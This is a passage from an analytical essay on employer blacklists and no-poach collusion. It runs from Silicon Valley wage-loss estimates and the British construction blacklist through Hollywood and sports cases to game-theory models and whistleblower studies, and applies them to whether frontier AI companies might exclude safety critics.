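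Gibson's total of about $3.1 billion is close to Leamer's $3.05 billion, but the two cover different groups of workers. Gibson's covers all the companies' salaried employees, 109,048 people who earned $52 billion in the period. If that was 5.6 per cent too little, they should have earned about $55.1 billion. Leamer's covers only the roughly 60,000 technical and creative staff in the final class action, who earned about $33 billion, according to Gibson's 2019 draft. Applying 5.6 per cent to this group gives a loss of only about $2 billion. For Leamer's figure to be right, the shortfall would have to be about 8 per cent. Bonuses may explain some of the difference, since Leamer counted them and Gibson's total doesn't.

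### Could something else explain the gap?

The agreements ended in the middle of a financial crisis, which is a bigger problem for Leamer than for Gibson. Pay in 2008 and 2009 may have been low because of the recession, and a comparison with other years at the same company can confuse the two causes unless the regression allows for the economy correctly. Gibson's comparison companies went through the same recession. It could still mislead if it hit the colluding companies harder, but the gap was already about as wide in 2007, before the worst of the crisis. (The 2007 estimate by itself could be chance.)

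A harder objection to dismiss is that Apple and Google did extraordinarily well after 2009 and might have raised pay faster than Cisco or Microsoft anyway. Gibson's data begin in 2007, so they show the pay gap closing but not opening. An early check provides some evidence against this objection. Within the colluding companies, each agreement was associated with about 3 per cent lower pay for technical staff and almost no change for other staff. Success would probably have raised everyone's pay, though a rich company might well spend its money on engineers first.

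Gibson's reliance on self-reported salaries is less of a problem than it may seem. The 2019 draft checks some of them against pay figures from the lawsuit. One plaintiff, a computer scientist at Adobe, earned $118,226 in 2008, while the Glassdoor average for that job was $122,238. Across the few comparisons available, the typical difference was about $2,100 for salary but almost $32,000 for bonuses and stock, which is another reason to treat the stock results cautiously. If Adobe's staff always exaggerate by the same percentage, the exaggeration cancels out when Gibson compares changes over time. Self-reporting would bias the estimate only if who reported, or how they reported, changed differently at the colluding companies than at other companies around 2009.

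The comparison companies may also have colluded. NBER's *Overlap in Corporate Leadership Increases Collusion* (2025) says that the wave of agreements eventually implicated 65 companies, and Conversable Economist quotes a list of participants that includes Microsoft. If Microsoft was also holding pay down, comparing the colluding companies with it understates the loss, and the true figure was larger than 5.6 per cent.

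A study of franchise workers, a very different workforce, found an effect of similar size. In 2018 Washington State's attorney general began a campaign against clauses that stopped one branch of a franchise chain from hiring another branch's workers. *The Effect of Franchise No-poaching Restrictions on Worker Earnings* (Callaci, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the campaign raised pay in job advertisements by 6 per cent.

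There is fairly good evidence that the agreements cost engineers around 5 per cent of their salaries. The total loss is less certain, and anything from $2 billion to somewhat over $3 billion is plausible.

### Would the penalty deter anyone?

The seven companies paid $435 million in the class action, about 14 per cent of Leamer's estimate and about 22 per cent of the lower figure of $2 billion.

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is at least as large as the gain. If the companies gained the $3.05 billion their workers lost, the chance of paying a $435 million penalty would have to be 700 per cent to deter them, or 460 per cent if they gained only $2 billion. Even a company certain of getting caught would therefore still profit, unless the agreements had saved it less than about 1.3 per cent of its technical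 staff's pay.

The companies could in principle have faced a much larger penalty, because federal antitrust law triples the damages that a jury awards. A complete win for the employees could have cost them more than $9 billion. That would deter companies that expected at least a one-in-three chance of paying it. But the authorities have to discover the agreement first, and then the employees have to win. If each has an even chance, the chance of both is one in four and the expected cost is about $2.3 billion, which is less than Leamer's estimate of the gain but more than the lower estimate.

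This arithmetic leaves out some of the companies' losses. They paid their own lawyers, and the agreements also kept them from hiring people they wanted. A separate group of animation and visual-effects workers won another $168 million in settlements. But the companies had the use of the money for years before they paid any of it back.

The executives who made the agreements paid nothing themselves. Conversable Economist quotes the legal scholars Eric Posner and Ruth Zheng, who point out that none of the executives faced a legal sanction because the Justice Department didn't prosecute. In 2016 the department announced that it would treat plain no-poach agreements as crimes in future. The risk of prosecution may deter a chief executive more than a financial penalty that shareholders will pay.

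Wage damages would do even less to deter a blacklist. If several AI companies shut out one engineer who would have earned $500,000 a year, two years of lost pay would come to $1 million, or $3 million after tripling, which is a negligible amount for a frontier AI company.

### The people who are missing from pay data

Pay data can show that workers as a group were underpaid, but not whether any company excluded a particular person. Suppose ten critics in a workforce of 60,000 engineers had to take jobs at half their former pay. Average pay would fall by less than 0.01 per cent, far too little for Gibson's method to detect.

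Leamer's payroll records have a different gap, because they list only people the companies hired. The four engineers Google turned away in Paris at Jobs's request never appeared on Google's payroll, and three of them had already left Apple's payroll.

In the 2019 draft, Gibson also found that workers at colluding companies were about 6 percentage points less likely to leave for another colluding company while the agreements lasted. The estimate is imprecise, and it can't distinguish someone who applied and was turned down from someone who never heard about the job.

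## How have blacklists worked in other industries?

Pay data can't show who was shut out of an industry, so most of what outsiders know about blacklists comes from the few that became public. The best-documented one is British. Two of the other cases below are not blacklists in the strict sense, because baseball's owners acted against a whole class of players, and nobody has proved that American football's team owners colluded.

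| Case | Who ran it | What put a person at risk | What exposed it | What those affected received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British construction, 1993–2009 | An association that building firms paid for | Union activity, safety complaints, politics, gossip | A newspaper article, then a raid by the data-protection regulator | A settlement worth millions of pounds, in 2016 |
| Hollywood, 1947 to about 1960 | Film studios, under outside pressure | Suspected communism | The studios announced it | Very little |
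| Baseball, 1985–1988 | The clubs' owners | Being out of contract | A union grievance | $280 million among many players |
| American football, from 2017 (alleged) | Nobody, according to the league | Protesting during the national anthem | The player's own grievance | A confidential settlement |
| Chinese technology, since 2017 | An alliance of companies | Dismissal for bribery or other misconduct | Its members publicise it | Unknown |

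### The card index in Droitwich

British employers were paying for information about troublesome workers long before 1993. The Economic League, founded in 1919 to fight what its members saw as subversion, kept a database of union and political activists. Barrow's *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (blacklists) regulations 2010* describes such vetting as particularly widespread in construction and finance in the 1980s and 1990s. Construction firms had formed their own group inside the League after a national strike in the early 1970s.

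The League closed in 1993, after journalists and a parliamentary committee had looked into its files, but the construction firms decided to keep their files. The Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), for which British MPs questioned many of the people involved, describes how the building firm Sir Robert McAlpine lent £10,000 to buy the files and put up another £10,000 to start a new body, the Consulting Association. Ian Kerr, who had worked for the League since 1969, ran it from an office in Droitwich, a small town in the English Midlands.

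Kerr explained to the committee how a check worked. A firm that needed 20 workers might get 50 applications. A clerk in its personnel department faxed the names to Droitwich, where Kerr compared them with his cards. He then phoned the clerk and said "All clear", or "All clear, except" a certain name, and told the clerk nothing more. Kerr then phoned the firm's main contact, usually a human resources director, and read out the card. The contact decided what to do. The lists of names went into the bin at the end of each working day.

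So even the clerk who sent the names didn't know what the worker had allegedly done. At Skanska, a Swedish-owned builder, the finance department paid the association's invoices without asking what they were for, because the human resources director had signed them.

The checks were cheap. Members paid between £1 and £2.20 for each name, plus an annual fee. The regulator put the fee at about £3,000, according to Personnel Today's *Blacklisting ban call after construction sector data protection scandal*, while Kerr said it began at £3,500. Skanska worked out from old invoices that it had checked about 66,000 names. More than 90,000 people worked on its sites in 2008 alone, so at these prices it could check workers routinely.

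The files the regulator seized covered 3,213 workers, according to the UK Parliament's *MPs call for evidence on blacklisting in employment* (2012). Forty-three companies or divisions of companies had subscribed at some point.

### What the cards said

Ian Davidson, who chaired the committee, read some of the cards and published extracts without names. Most concern union activity or left-wing politics, but several are about safety. One reads, "After taking on showed signs of militancy over safety." Another records that the worker had raised health and safety issues with the site manager, and a third that the worker had become a safety representative. The inquiry grew out of an earlier one into workplace safety, at which witnesses said that people who reported hazards on building sites became known as troublemakers. Nobody has published a count of the safety entries, so they may have been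 a small share of all the entries.

Some people were given cards for even less. One man's card contained only his address, date of birth, insurance number, trade and whose son he was. The files also held a list of at least 500 people whom the association believed to have worked on an extension of London's Jubilee Line, where there had been labour disputes. Much of the material was gossip ("bad all round", "young nutter"), and not all of it came from employers. According to several cards, the electricians' union had advised against hiring the person.

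The Scottish Affairs Committee's extracts also show some of the consequences. On one man's card, seven companies had recorded between 2001 and 2008 that they did not employ him. In 2005 another worker asked a friend, a project manager, why a firm had turned him down. The friend said that the worker had failed the company's security check, and added that he had worked on its sites for six years through subcontractors and was one of its best workers. The firm decided to "note and monitor" him. As far as the card shows, he never learned about the association.

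Some of the companies argued that this was not a blacklist, because a person with a card could still get a job. The committee called that "evasive wordplay". The committee was surely right about the purpose of the files, but the companies had a point about how members used them. Kerr said that some firms ignored old or minor entries while others, particularly the Balfour Beatty companies, were "hard-nosed", and at least one card records that a company hired the man anyway. The association supplied the information and didn't need to force members to act on it, because enough of them refused to hire the people listed to keep some out of work for years.

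### Exposure and compensation

Alan Wainwright, a manager at a Balfour Beatty subsidiary, wrote to his head office in 2005 to complain that the company was vetting recruits for union militancy. He resigned the next year and lost a claim against the company at an employment tribunal. He told the committee that he was then put on a blacklist and could not get work.

*The Guardian* ran an article about blacklisting in June 2008. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's data-protection law, read the article, traced the association to Droitwich and raided its office there in February 2009. By then the association had operated for 16 years, even though two or three people at each member firm had access to it.

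The investigators had a warrant only for the construction blacklist, and took between 5 and 10 per cent of the papers in the office. Kerr later confirmed that he had also held files on environmental activists. Those files no longer exist. The ICO's *Construction employment deny list*, the regulator's short history, describes a 30-year conspiracy that involved the police and security services as well as the builders.

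The penalties were small. Kerr was fined £5,000 for breaking data-protection law, and Sir Robert McAlpine paid the fine. The ICO ordered 14 companies to stop using the database but fined none of them. Balfour Beatty told the committee that none of its staff had lost their jobs over the blacklisting, because they had only followed company policy.

Most of the workers on file did not find out. The ICO opened a helpline and relied on people to call. About 2,400 did, and the ICO matched 198 of them to a card, 6 per cent of the people in the index. It didn't write to the others on file, saying that many of the addresses were incomplete or out of date. Even a worker with proof could lose a claim. Carillion, another member, accepted that Dave Smith had been on the blacklist, but a tribunal rejected his claim because he had worked for a subcontractor, not Carillion itself.

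In 2014 the committee proposed that firms which failed to make amends should lose public contracts (UK Parliament's *Blacklist the Blacklisters, say Scottish Affairs Committee* (2014)). Eight companies set up a compensation scheme, but the committee's final report condemned it as an "act of bad faith", partly because the publicity implied that the unions had agreed to it (UK Parliament's *Unilateral blacklisting compensation scheme an "act of bad faith"* (2015)). The unions settled with the construction firms in 2016, seven years after the raid. Unite, the largest of the unions, said that its 256 claimants would share just over £10 million, or about £40,000 each. That might replace a year or two of wages for someone who had spent a decade out of the trade.

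### A ban that covers only union members

The British government had the power to ban blacklists from 1999 but did not use it until a year after the raid. *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* came into force on 2 March 2010 and forbid anyone to compile, use, sell or supply a list of union members or activists in order to discriminate against them. A worker who loses a job offer because of such a list can complain to an employment tribunal or sue for damages, including for injured feelings.

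The regulations apply only to union membership and union activities. A bricklayer who tells the site manager about unsafe scaffolding, with no union involved, may get no protection from them if he is blacklisted for it. An AI researcher who warns about a dangerous model would usually be in the same position.

Parliament has since widened the government's powers, though not in this respect. Section 67 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, in force since 18 February 2026, lets ministers ban employers from using a list of union members to discriminate, even if whoever compiled it had an innocent purpose, such as organising a meeting. It also lets ministers treat a company that has someone else do the blacklisting as having done it itself.

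These are powers to make rules that don't exist yet. Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*, a guide for human resources staff, gives 2027 as their expected date and says they will extend to lists created by predictive technology. In early 2026 the law firm Osborne Clarke was still waiting for the government to consult on the details.

### Hollywood's public declaration

Hollywood's studios announced their blacklist in a press release. In October 1947 a congressional committee questioned film writers and directors about communism. Ten of them refused to answer, and the House of Representatives cited them for contempt. Within weeks about fifty film executives met at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York and declared that they would dismiss or suspend the ten and would not knowingly employ a communist. They conceded in their statement that the policy might hurt innocent people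 and create an atmosphere of fear.

Groups outside the industry then kept the policy going and made it much broader. In 1950 the publishers of an anti-communist newsletter released *Red Channels*, a booklet that named 151 people in radio and television. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, threatened to picket films. A studio that hired one of these people could lose ticket sales, whatever its executives thought of the person's politics.

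People could get off the list by testifying and naming others. Edward Dmytryk, one of the original ten, did this in 1951 and went back to directing. Producers also secretly hired people who were still on the list. The screenwriter Dalton Trumbo, another of the ten, kept working under false names for much lower fees, and one of his scripts won an Academy Award in 1957 under the name "Robert Rich". Trumbo was credited under his own name on two major films in 1960, and the blacklist soon lost most of its force, though some of the less famous people on it never worked in film again.

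### Proving it in baseball and American football

In the winter of 1985 Kirk Gibson, one of the best hitters in baseball, was a free agent, able to sign with any club. He went back to Detroit because no other club made him a serious offer. Nearly all of the thirty-odd free agents that winter had the same experience, although clubs had bid eagerly for free agents in earlier years. A year later Andre Dawson had so few offers that he gave the Chicago Cubs a signed contract and let them fill in the salary. They chose a figure well below his previous pay, and he was the league's most valuable player that season.

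The baseball players' union filed a grievance under its agreement with the owners, which forbade clubs to act in concert over players who were out of contract. The owners had wanted such a rule themselves, to stop players from bargaining together as two star pitchers once had. The union had no written pact between the clubs to show the arbitrator, Thomas Roberts, so it relied on how they had behaved. Clubs with quite different needs and budgets had lost interest in almost every available player at the same time, and regained it only when a player's old club said it didn't want him. Roberts ruled for the players in 1987.

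A second arbitrator, George Nicolau, found that the owners had colluded again in each of the next two winters. In the second, clubs reported their offers to a shared "information bank" so that no club would bid more than it had to. The arbitrators awarded $113 million in lost salaries for the three seasons, and in 1990 the owners settled all the claims for $280 million.

Colin Kaepernick's case shows how much harder this is for one person. Kaepernick, a quarterback for San Francisco, knelt during the national anthem in 2016 to protest racial injustice. He left the team in March 2017, and none of the NFL's 32 teams signed him. That month, President Donald Trump said at a rally that owners were avoiding Kaepernick because they feared a hostile presidential tweet. In October, Kaepernick filed a grievance accusing the owners of collusion.

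Under the league's collective agreement, a team's failure to sign a player does not prove collusion, even when combined with evidence of how well he plays, so Kaepernick needed evidence of an agreement. An obvious alternative explanation was that each owner had worried separately about angry fans and an angry president. His playing record was also open to argument. In his last season he threw 16 touchdowns and only 4 interceptions, but his team lost 10 of the 11 games he started.

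The arbitrator, Stephen Burbank, refused to dismiss the case in August 2018, so he evidently thought Kaepernick had enough evidence for a full hearing. The league settled in February 2019, before the hearing ended, and both sides agreed to keep the terms secret. Eric Reid, a teammate who had knelt beside Kaepernick and filed a similar grievance, had by then signed with another team. His signing is some evidence against a league-wide ban on protesters, though Kaepernick was far better known and never played in the league again.

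A settlement of this kind doesn't establish whether there was an agreement. In 2015 an arbitrator did rule on a collusion claim by Barry Bonds, baseball's record home-run hitter, and rejected it. No club had signed Bonds after 2007, when prosecutors charged him with lying about steroids. He and Kaepernick could each point only to their own treatment, whereas the union in the 1980s could point to dozens of players whom clubs had suddenly stopped wanting. Each man had also done something that might put off any employer.

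### The Chinese alliance

Several of China's largest technology companies openly share records of employees they have dismissed. JD.com, an online retailer, and Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, are leading members of the Sunshine Integrity Alliance, launched in 2017. Dao Insights' *China's tech giants are closing ranks on corruption* reports that members exchange misconduct records, which in effect restricts where offenders can work next. The article says ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also uses industry blacklists.

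The stated purpose is to fight corruption, and there is a lot of it. Employees of a large platform can decide which shops may open on it or which videos people see, and some have taken money for those decisions. Caixin Global's *Corruption Among Employees of Major Tech Firms Rivals Government Officials* (2025) describes one who took 3 million yuan (about $400,000) for misusing a video platform's administrative privileges. Tencent dismissed more than 100 people in 2024 and referred 20 of them to the police. The other 80 or so would have no criminal record for a new employer to find, which is presumably why the companies want to share their own records.

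There is little public evidence about how someone can appeal an entry, how long it stays, or whether any company has used the records against a critic. There may have been no misuse, or the people affected may have no way to show it.

AI staff can already be reported in this way. Tencent develops frontier models, and in October 2024 ByteDance announced that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model and had informed industry associations and the intern's university. Employers can fairly warn each other about deliberate sabotage, but a shared record usually contains the employer's version of events. If OpenAI belonged to a similar alliance, its rivals might read only that the three safety researchers it dismissed in October had mishandled sensitive information, and not that the researchers deny it.

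### Would the same conditions hold among AI companies?

Employers in all of these industries already had an organisation through which to act together, whether it was a trade association, a sports league or the Economic League. The frontier AI companies also have one, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about security threats. There is no public evidence that they share information about employees, but a list of people dismissed for leaking secrets could easily begin as a security measure, just as the Chinese list began as a measure against bribery.

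More than forty British building firms kept their blacklist quiet for 16 years, so five AI companies could keep one quiet too. They would also need far less record-keeping. Kerr kept a card index because no manager at Skanska could remember which of 90,000 workers had once led a strike in Glasgow, but a recruiter at an AI company can look up a public critic in a minute. Investigators who raided the company's offices might find no records to seize, even if it had refused to hire the critic for speaking out.

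If an engineer has complained only inside the company, rivals wouldn't know unless somebody told them. One phone call between executives might be enough to stop a rival from hiring the engineer, given that Google dropped plans to hire four engineers in Paris after a single email from Steve Jobs. But any such contact creates a chance of finding evidence.

The building firms also had much less to lose by refusing people than AI companies would. They could replace an electrician the same day, whereas a strike might delay a contract and incur penalties. The best AI researchers are more like Trumbo, whose scripts were so good that producers broke their own rules to get them, though they paid him less than the usual price. Junior engineers and policy staff are more like the electrician because they are easier to replace.

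AI companies have so far faced little of the public pressure that sustained the Hollywood blacklist and may have kept Kaepernick out of football. Few chatbot users could name the people who trained the model, whereas cinema audiences knew the names on film posters. A government that was also a large customer could apply similar pressure less publicly.

AI employees would find it harder to prove collusion than the athletes did. Baseball and football players had unions, contracts that forbade employers to act together, and arbitrators who could examine the evidence. Few people at frontier AI companies have a union contract, so most would have to rely on general law. Like Kaepernick, a single critic would have to show that several employers had agreed to do what each might have done anyway.

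## Why would rival employers all refuse the same person?

An employer that turns away a good engineer loses that person's work, and a rival can hire the engineer the next day. So when every employer in an industry refuses the same person, each must expect refusing to bring some benefit or avoid some harm. Sometimes an employer benefits from refusing only because the others refuse too, and sometimes it doesn't want the person regardless of what the others do. These two kinds of refusal end under different conditions.

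### Keeping a promise that no court will enforce

Economists who study how rivals cooperate have mostly looked at prices. Suppose four companies sell the same product and all charge a high price. Together they earn $100 million a year more than they would if they competed, or $25 million each. Any one of them could cut its price slightly and take the whole $100 million for a year. The others would then cut their prices too, and none of them would earn the extra profit again.

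Whether a company resists the temptation depends on how much it cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, d, which is the value today of a dollar received next year. If d is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents. An income of $25 million every year, starting now, is then worth

25 × (1 + d + d² + …) = 25 / (1 − d)

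in millions of dollars. Cutting the price brings in 100 once. The company therefore keeps the price high if 25 / (1 − d) is at least 100, which means that d must be at least 0.75. For n equal companies sharing a total extra profit of P, the condition is

(P/n) / (1 − d) ≥ P, or d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With 20 companies, d must be at least 0.95, because each company's share falls to $5 million a year but it can still take the full $100 million by cheating. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) also express the condition as an interest rate in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. By their formula, four companies can collude at any rate up to 33 per cent a year, but 20 companies can do so only at rates up to about 5 per cent.

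The same reasoning applies when companies hold down pay together, except that the one that defects offers slightly more and gets the best staff.

The year in this example is the time rivals take to notice a breach and react. If d is 0.9 a year, four companies can keep colluding even when a price cut stays secret for two years, but not three. Twenty companies couldn't keep colluding if they took a year to react, but could if they reacted within a month. So collusion is easier with fewer companies and quicker detection.

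Companies don't have to be equally patient to collude. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* shows that only their average discount factor has to exceed the threshold, because a patient company can give an impatient one a larger share of the market. Bruttel tested pairs of sellers in a laboratory and found that collusion was less likely when the threshold was higher, although in theory it makes no difference how far companies exceed it.

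The model gives a condition under which collusion could last, but Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economic theory is little help in predicting whether companies will start colluding, so four AI companies could easily meet the condition and still compete.

### One engineer instead of a whole market

A company that breaks a blacklist gains one person, not a whole market, so the calculation changes. Suppose Nora Lindqvist, the invented engineer who told a newspaper that her employer had skipped safety tests, applies to a rival. Let G be the rival's gain, net of pay, from hiring her instead of the next-best applicant. Let B be each company's yearly gain when all of them refuse to hire known critics.

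B probably comes from the fear that a blacklist spreads among other engineers, which spares their employers some embarrassing disclosures.

A company that hires Lindqvist gets G straight away. If the other companies respond by giving up the blacklist, it loses B in every later year. Those losses are worth dB + d²B + d³B and so on, which adds up to dB / (1 − d). The company therefore refuses her if

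G ≤ dB / (1 − d).

If d is 0.9, the right-hand side is nine times B. If Lindqvist is worth $5 million to the company, B must be at least about $0.56 million a year for the company to refuse her. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured B for an AI company, but $0.56 million is not much for a large company. If a safety scandal would cost the company $100 million, the blacklist would be worth that much if it reduced the yearly chance of a scandal by a little over half a percentage point.

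The required benefit, B, rises with the value of her skills and with the chance that the company could hire her without rivals noticing. If rivals notice the breach with probability q, and otherwise never find out, the expected loss is only q times as large, so B must be larger to compensate.

| Gain from hiring her (G) | B needed if rivals are certain to notice | B needed if the chance is one in two | B needed if the chance is one in ten |
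|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $56,000 | $111,000 | $556,000 |
| $5 million | $556,000 | $1.1 million | $5.6 million |
| $50 million | $5.6 million | $11.1 million | $55.6 million |

The last column probably exaggerates how much secrecy protects her, because rivals who miss the hire this year can still discover it next year. If they have a one-in-ten chance of noticing each year, a B of only about $1.1 million is enough to keep the $5 million engineer out. And a public critic could hardly take a new job in secret. A company could more easily defy the others and hire someone who had complained only internally, if it knew about the complaint at all.

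The companies aren't dividing a fixed profit, so the number of companies does not appear in this condition. The number still matters, because each extra company might value Lindqvist above the limit. The others can't easily persuade such a company to cooperate, because they have no market share to offer it.

The calculation also assumes that one hire destroys the whole arrangement, which may be too strong. If three companies went on refusing critics after the fourth hired one, engineers would still have much to fear. If the fourth company kept half the benefit, it would have only half as much to lose, and B would have to be twice as large, about $1.1 million, to keep it from hiring a critic. But rivals can also punish a company in ways unrelated to the blacklist. A threat to recruit its staff, like the one Steve Jobs made to Adobe, could cost a company far more than B.

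### When a company needs no promise at all

G can also be negative. Suppose Lindqvist's work would be worth $2 million more to a company than the next-best applicant's, but the company thinks she is 5 percentage points more likely to publicize its own failings, which would cost it $50 million. That extra risk has an expected cost of $2.5 million. Hiring her would leave the company $500,000 worse off on average, so it turns her down even if every rival would take her.

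This refusal is independent of B. If the company put the extra risk at 3 percentage points, the expected cost would fall to $1.5 million and it would hire her. A company can't estimate such a probability nearly that precisely, so the decision may depend on whether a particular manager finds her alarming.

### Greif's traders

In a case between these two, nobody forces an employer to refuse, but refusing pays only because the others refuse too. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, modelled this with the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean. A merchant in Old Cairo might send goods to Palermo for an agent to sell. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the merchant was too far away to check.

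According to Greif, the traders solved this by forming a coalition. They employed only each other as agents, and none would ever employ an agent who had cheated any member. If a known cheat later traded on his own account, other members could cheat him without damaging their reputations.

Greif argued that a merchant would turn down a capable agent who had robbed somebody else because a known cheat costs more to keep honest. To take an invented example, suppose an agent could steal 100 dinars. If he has a clean record, he can expect work from other merchants worth 60 dinars, which he would lose if his employer caught him stealing. His employer needs to offer him only another 40 dinars' worth of future pay to make honesty worthwhile. A known cheat has already lost the other work and would need the full 100, so the merchant hires the agent with the clean record.

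Nobody has to punish a merchant for hiring a cheat, because doing so is a bad bargain, though only as long as the other merchants refuse the cheat. If they were willing to hire him, he would have their 60 dinars to lose as well, and he'd be no more expensive than anyone else. So merchants keep refusing him because they expect each other to refuse him.

Scholars dispute whether the Maghribi traders did this. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, returned to Greif's source, the letters found in a storeroom attached to a Cairo synagogue, and concluded that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed. The traders used both Jewish and Muslim courts, and the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. In the published version, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders had a web of trusted associates that helped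 to enforce contracts informally. Greif replied in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders: Refuting Edwards and Ogilvie*. The model's logic doesn't depend on who is right about the letters, but the dispute makes the traders a weak example of a blacklist that worked without courts.

### Is a critic like a cheat?

Some of Greif's conditions do hold among AI companies. The group is small and its members know who belongs to it. News also has to reach everyone quickly, and *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) describes the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, with plenty of gossip in San Francisco. Greif's basic reasoning also applies. An engineer whom nobody else will hire has only her present job to lose by speaking out again, whereas a colleague with a clean record would also lose the chance of being hired elsewhere.

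But an agent who steals from one merchant has the same financial motive to steal from the next. Lindqvist, by contrast, objected to skipped safety tests, so she has nothing to tell a newspaper if her new employer runs them. In at least 87 per cent of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower seemed to have acted at least partly for moral reasons. Someone like that is a risk mainly to employers who do something she considers wrong. Still, a company may not know what a new employee would object to, or whether its own tests would satisfy her.

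Another difference is that an AI company may gain customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators when an engineer exposes its main rival, whereas a merchant in Cairo gained little when an agent robbed his neighbour. The engineer may therefore have helped the company before she applies to work there.

Hiring an outcast may also cost less in AI than in Greif's model, where an employer has to pay a cheat extra to keep him honest. An AI company that isn't worried about what Lindqvist might disclose doesn't have to pay that extra, and she may accept less than she is worth because she has few other offers. That gives every company in the blacklist another reason to break it. Hollywood producers got Dalton Trumbo's scripts cheaply because he too had few other offers.

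Greif's model therefore fits an engineer who sold trade secrets much better than one who warned about a danger. Rivals would have good reason to avoid an engineer who sold secrets, even without any agreement. But a recruiter at another company may not want to spend time finding out which of the two an applicant is, and so may also refuse the one who gave a warning.

### How people treat those who report

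Experiments offer some evidence on whether people shun a truth-teller without agreeing to do so. Reuben and Stephenson (2012), in *Nobody likes a rat*, had 192 students play a game in small groups. In each of nine rounds, the computer drew a random number of points for each student, usually between 0 and 300. The student then claimed a number and received that many points. Group members could see each other's drawn and claimed amounts.

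Any member could report the group for lying. If someone did, every member who had overclaimed lost three times the excess, and the person who reported got no reward. After every third round, one randomly chosen member of each three-person group had to leave.

For half the students, the computer assigned those who had left their group to a new one. For the other half, the remaining members of each group voted on whom to let in, and a single veto kept an applicant out. The voters knew whether each applicant had reported anyone. An applicant whom no group accepted earned nothing for the next three rounds.

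Voters vetoed 70 per cent of the applicants who had reported someone and 48 per cent of those who hadn't. Each group with a vacancy had two voters, and either could veto an applicant. If their votes were independent, an applicant who had reported someone had about a 9 per cent chance of getting into a given group, compared with about 27 per cent for one who hadn't. A modest prejudice in each voter can therefore become a much larger disadvantage when any one of them can reject a candidate, as often happens when several managers interview the same person.

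More surprisingly, students who had never lied also tended to veto the people who reported. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest students may have feared being tempted later, or may just have disliked people who seemed holier than thou. The experiment couldn't distinguish these explanations. Voters vetoed only 30 per cent of applicants with suspiciously high earnings, against 67 per cent of those with lower earnings.

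Students lied more and reported each other less when there was voting. When the computer assigned the groups, students who saw someone else lie reported it 32 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent of lies were punished. With voting, the figures were 17 and 24 per cent. Students in the voting version already lied more in the first three rounds, before anyone had voted. By the later rounds, everybody in about a fifth of their groups lied every time, which never happened in the version without voting. The students who reported most often earned the least, though that result is statistically weak.

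The students couldn't communicate during the game, so they vetoed independently. This is good evidence that a group can exclude someone without conspiring. It is weaker evidence about rival companies, because a student who reported threatened the people voting, while an engineer who exposed OpenAI threatens Google only if Google has something similar to hide. The students also earned about $23 each, and every applicant was equally productive, so no group lost rare skills by refusing one.

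In *Stuck between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Braun, Fisher and colleagues (2021) asked accounting professionals to assess a strong job candidate before and after telling them that the candidate had once been a whistleblower. The accountants became less willing to recommend hiring the candidate, but they were harsher still on a candidate who had discovered wrongdoing and not reported it internally. Among candidates who had told a superior who then did nothing, the accountants preferred those who went on to report the wrongdoing outside the company to those who gave up.

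Kellogg Insight's *Are Whistleblowers Seen as Heroes or Snitches?* (2024) describes six studies more favourable to whistleblowers, by Zachariah Berry, Ike Silver and Alex Shaw. In one, 200 people read about workplace misconduct, such as an employee at a technology company who admits to stealing another programmer's code. They thought a witness who reported it was more moral and would make a better leader than one who kept quiet, even if the wrongdoer was a close friend. In another, 100 human resources students also considered a witness who reported a friend more hirable.

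The results conflict less than they seem to because they come from different comparisons. Berry and colleagues found a preference for people who reported wrongdoing over people who saw it and said nothing, and the accountants shared that preference. A recruiter, however, usually compares a known whistleblower with applicants who, as far as anyone knows, never faced the choice. The closest evidence for that comparison is the accountants' first reaction, before and after learning about the candidate's past, which was negative.

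Lindqvist might get less moral credit than the witnesses in Berry and colleagues' study, because they reported a dishonest colleague to management and she accused management in a newspaper. People also gave no moral credit for reporting incompetence, or for reporting someone the witness already disliked. A company that wanted to discredit her could say she had misunderstood a technical decision or had a grudge against her boss.

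None of these participants had to face the consequences of their choice. The closest evidence from real hiring decisions concerns union supporters, whom British construction firms had blacklisted for years. Harvard Pop Center's *Novel audit study finds that employers did not discriminate against job applicants* (2021) summarises a study in which Nicole Kreisberg and Nathan Wilmers sent hundreds of invented résumés to employers with real vacancies. The employers did not discriminate against the résumés that indicated support for a union. That is encouraging, but a line on a résumé is much milder than a front-page story about the applicant's last employer.

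### Thirty whistleblowers and their careers

The experiments measure attitudes at one moment. It is harder to establish what happens to real whistleblowers over several years, partly because many stay anonymous. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent up to three hours reading interviews and news reports on each one.

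Between 57 and 67 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27 to 37 per cent), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30 per cent), and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, helped those of 17 to 30 per cent, and had little or no effect on the rest (23 to 40 per cent). The figures are ranges because some information was missing. For example, the lower figure for career harm includes none of the unclear cases, and the higher figure includes all of them.

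These are all famous cases, and in all of them the whistleblower got the information out. Neither list would include someone whom nobody believed and who then left the industry. Fame could distort the figures in either direction, because every employer recognises a famous whistleblower's name, but famous whistleblowers also have opportunities that others don't. One of the 30 is Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by a California utility she had never worked for. She received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a well-known campaigner.

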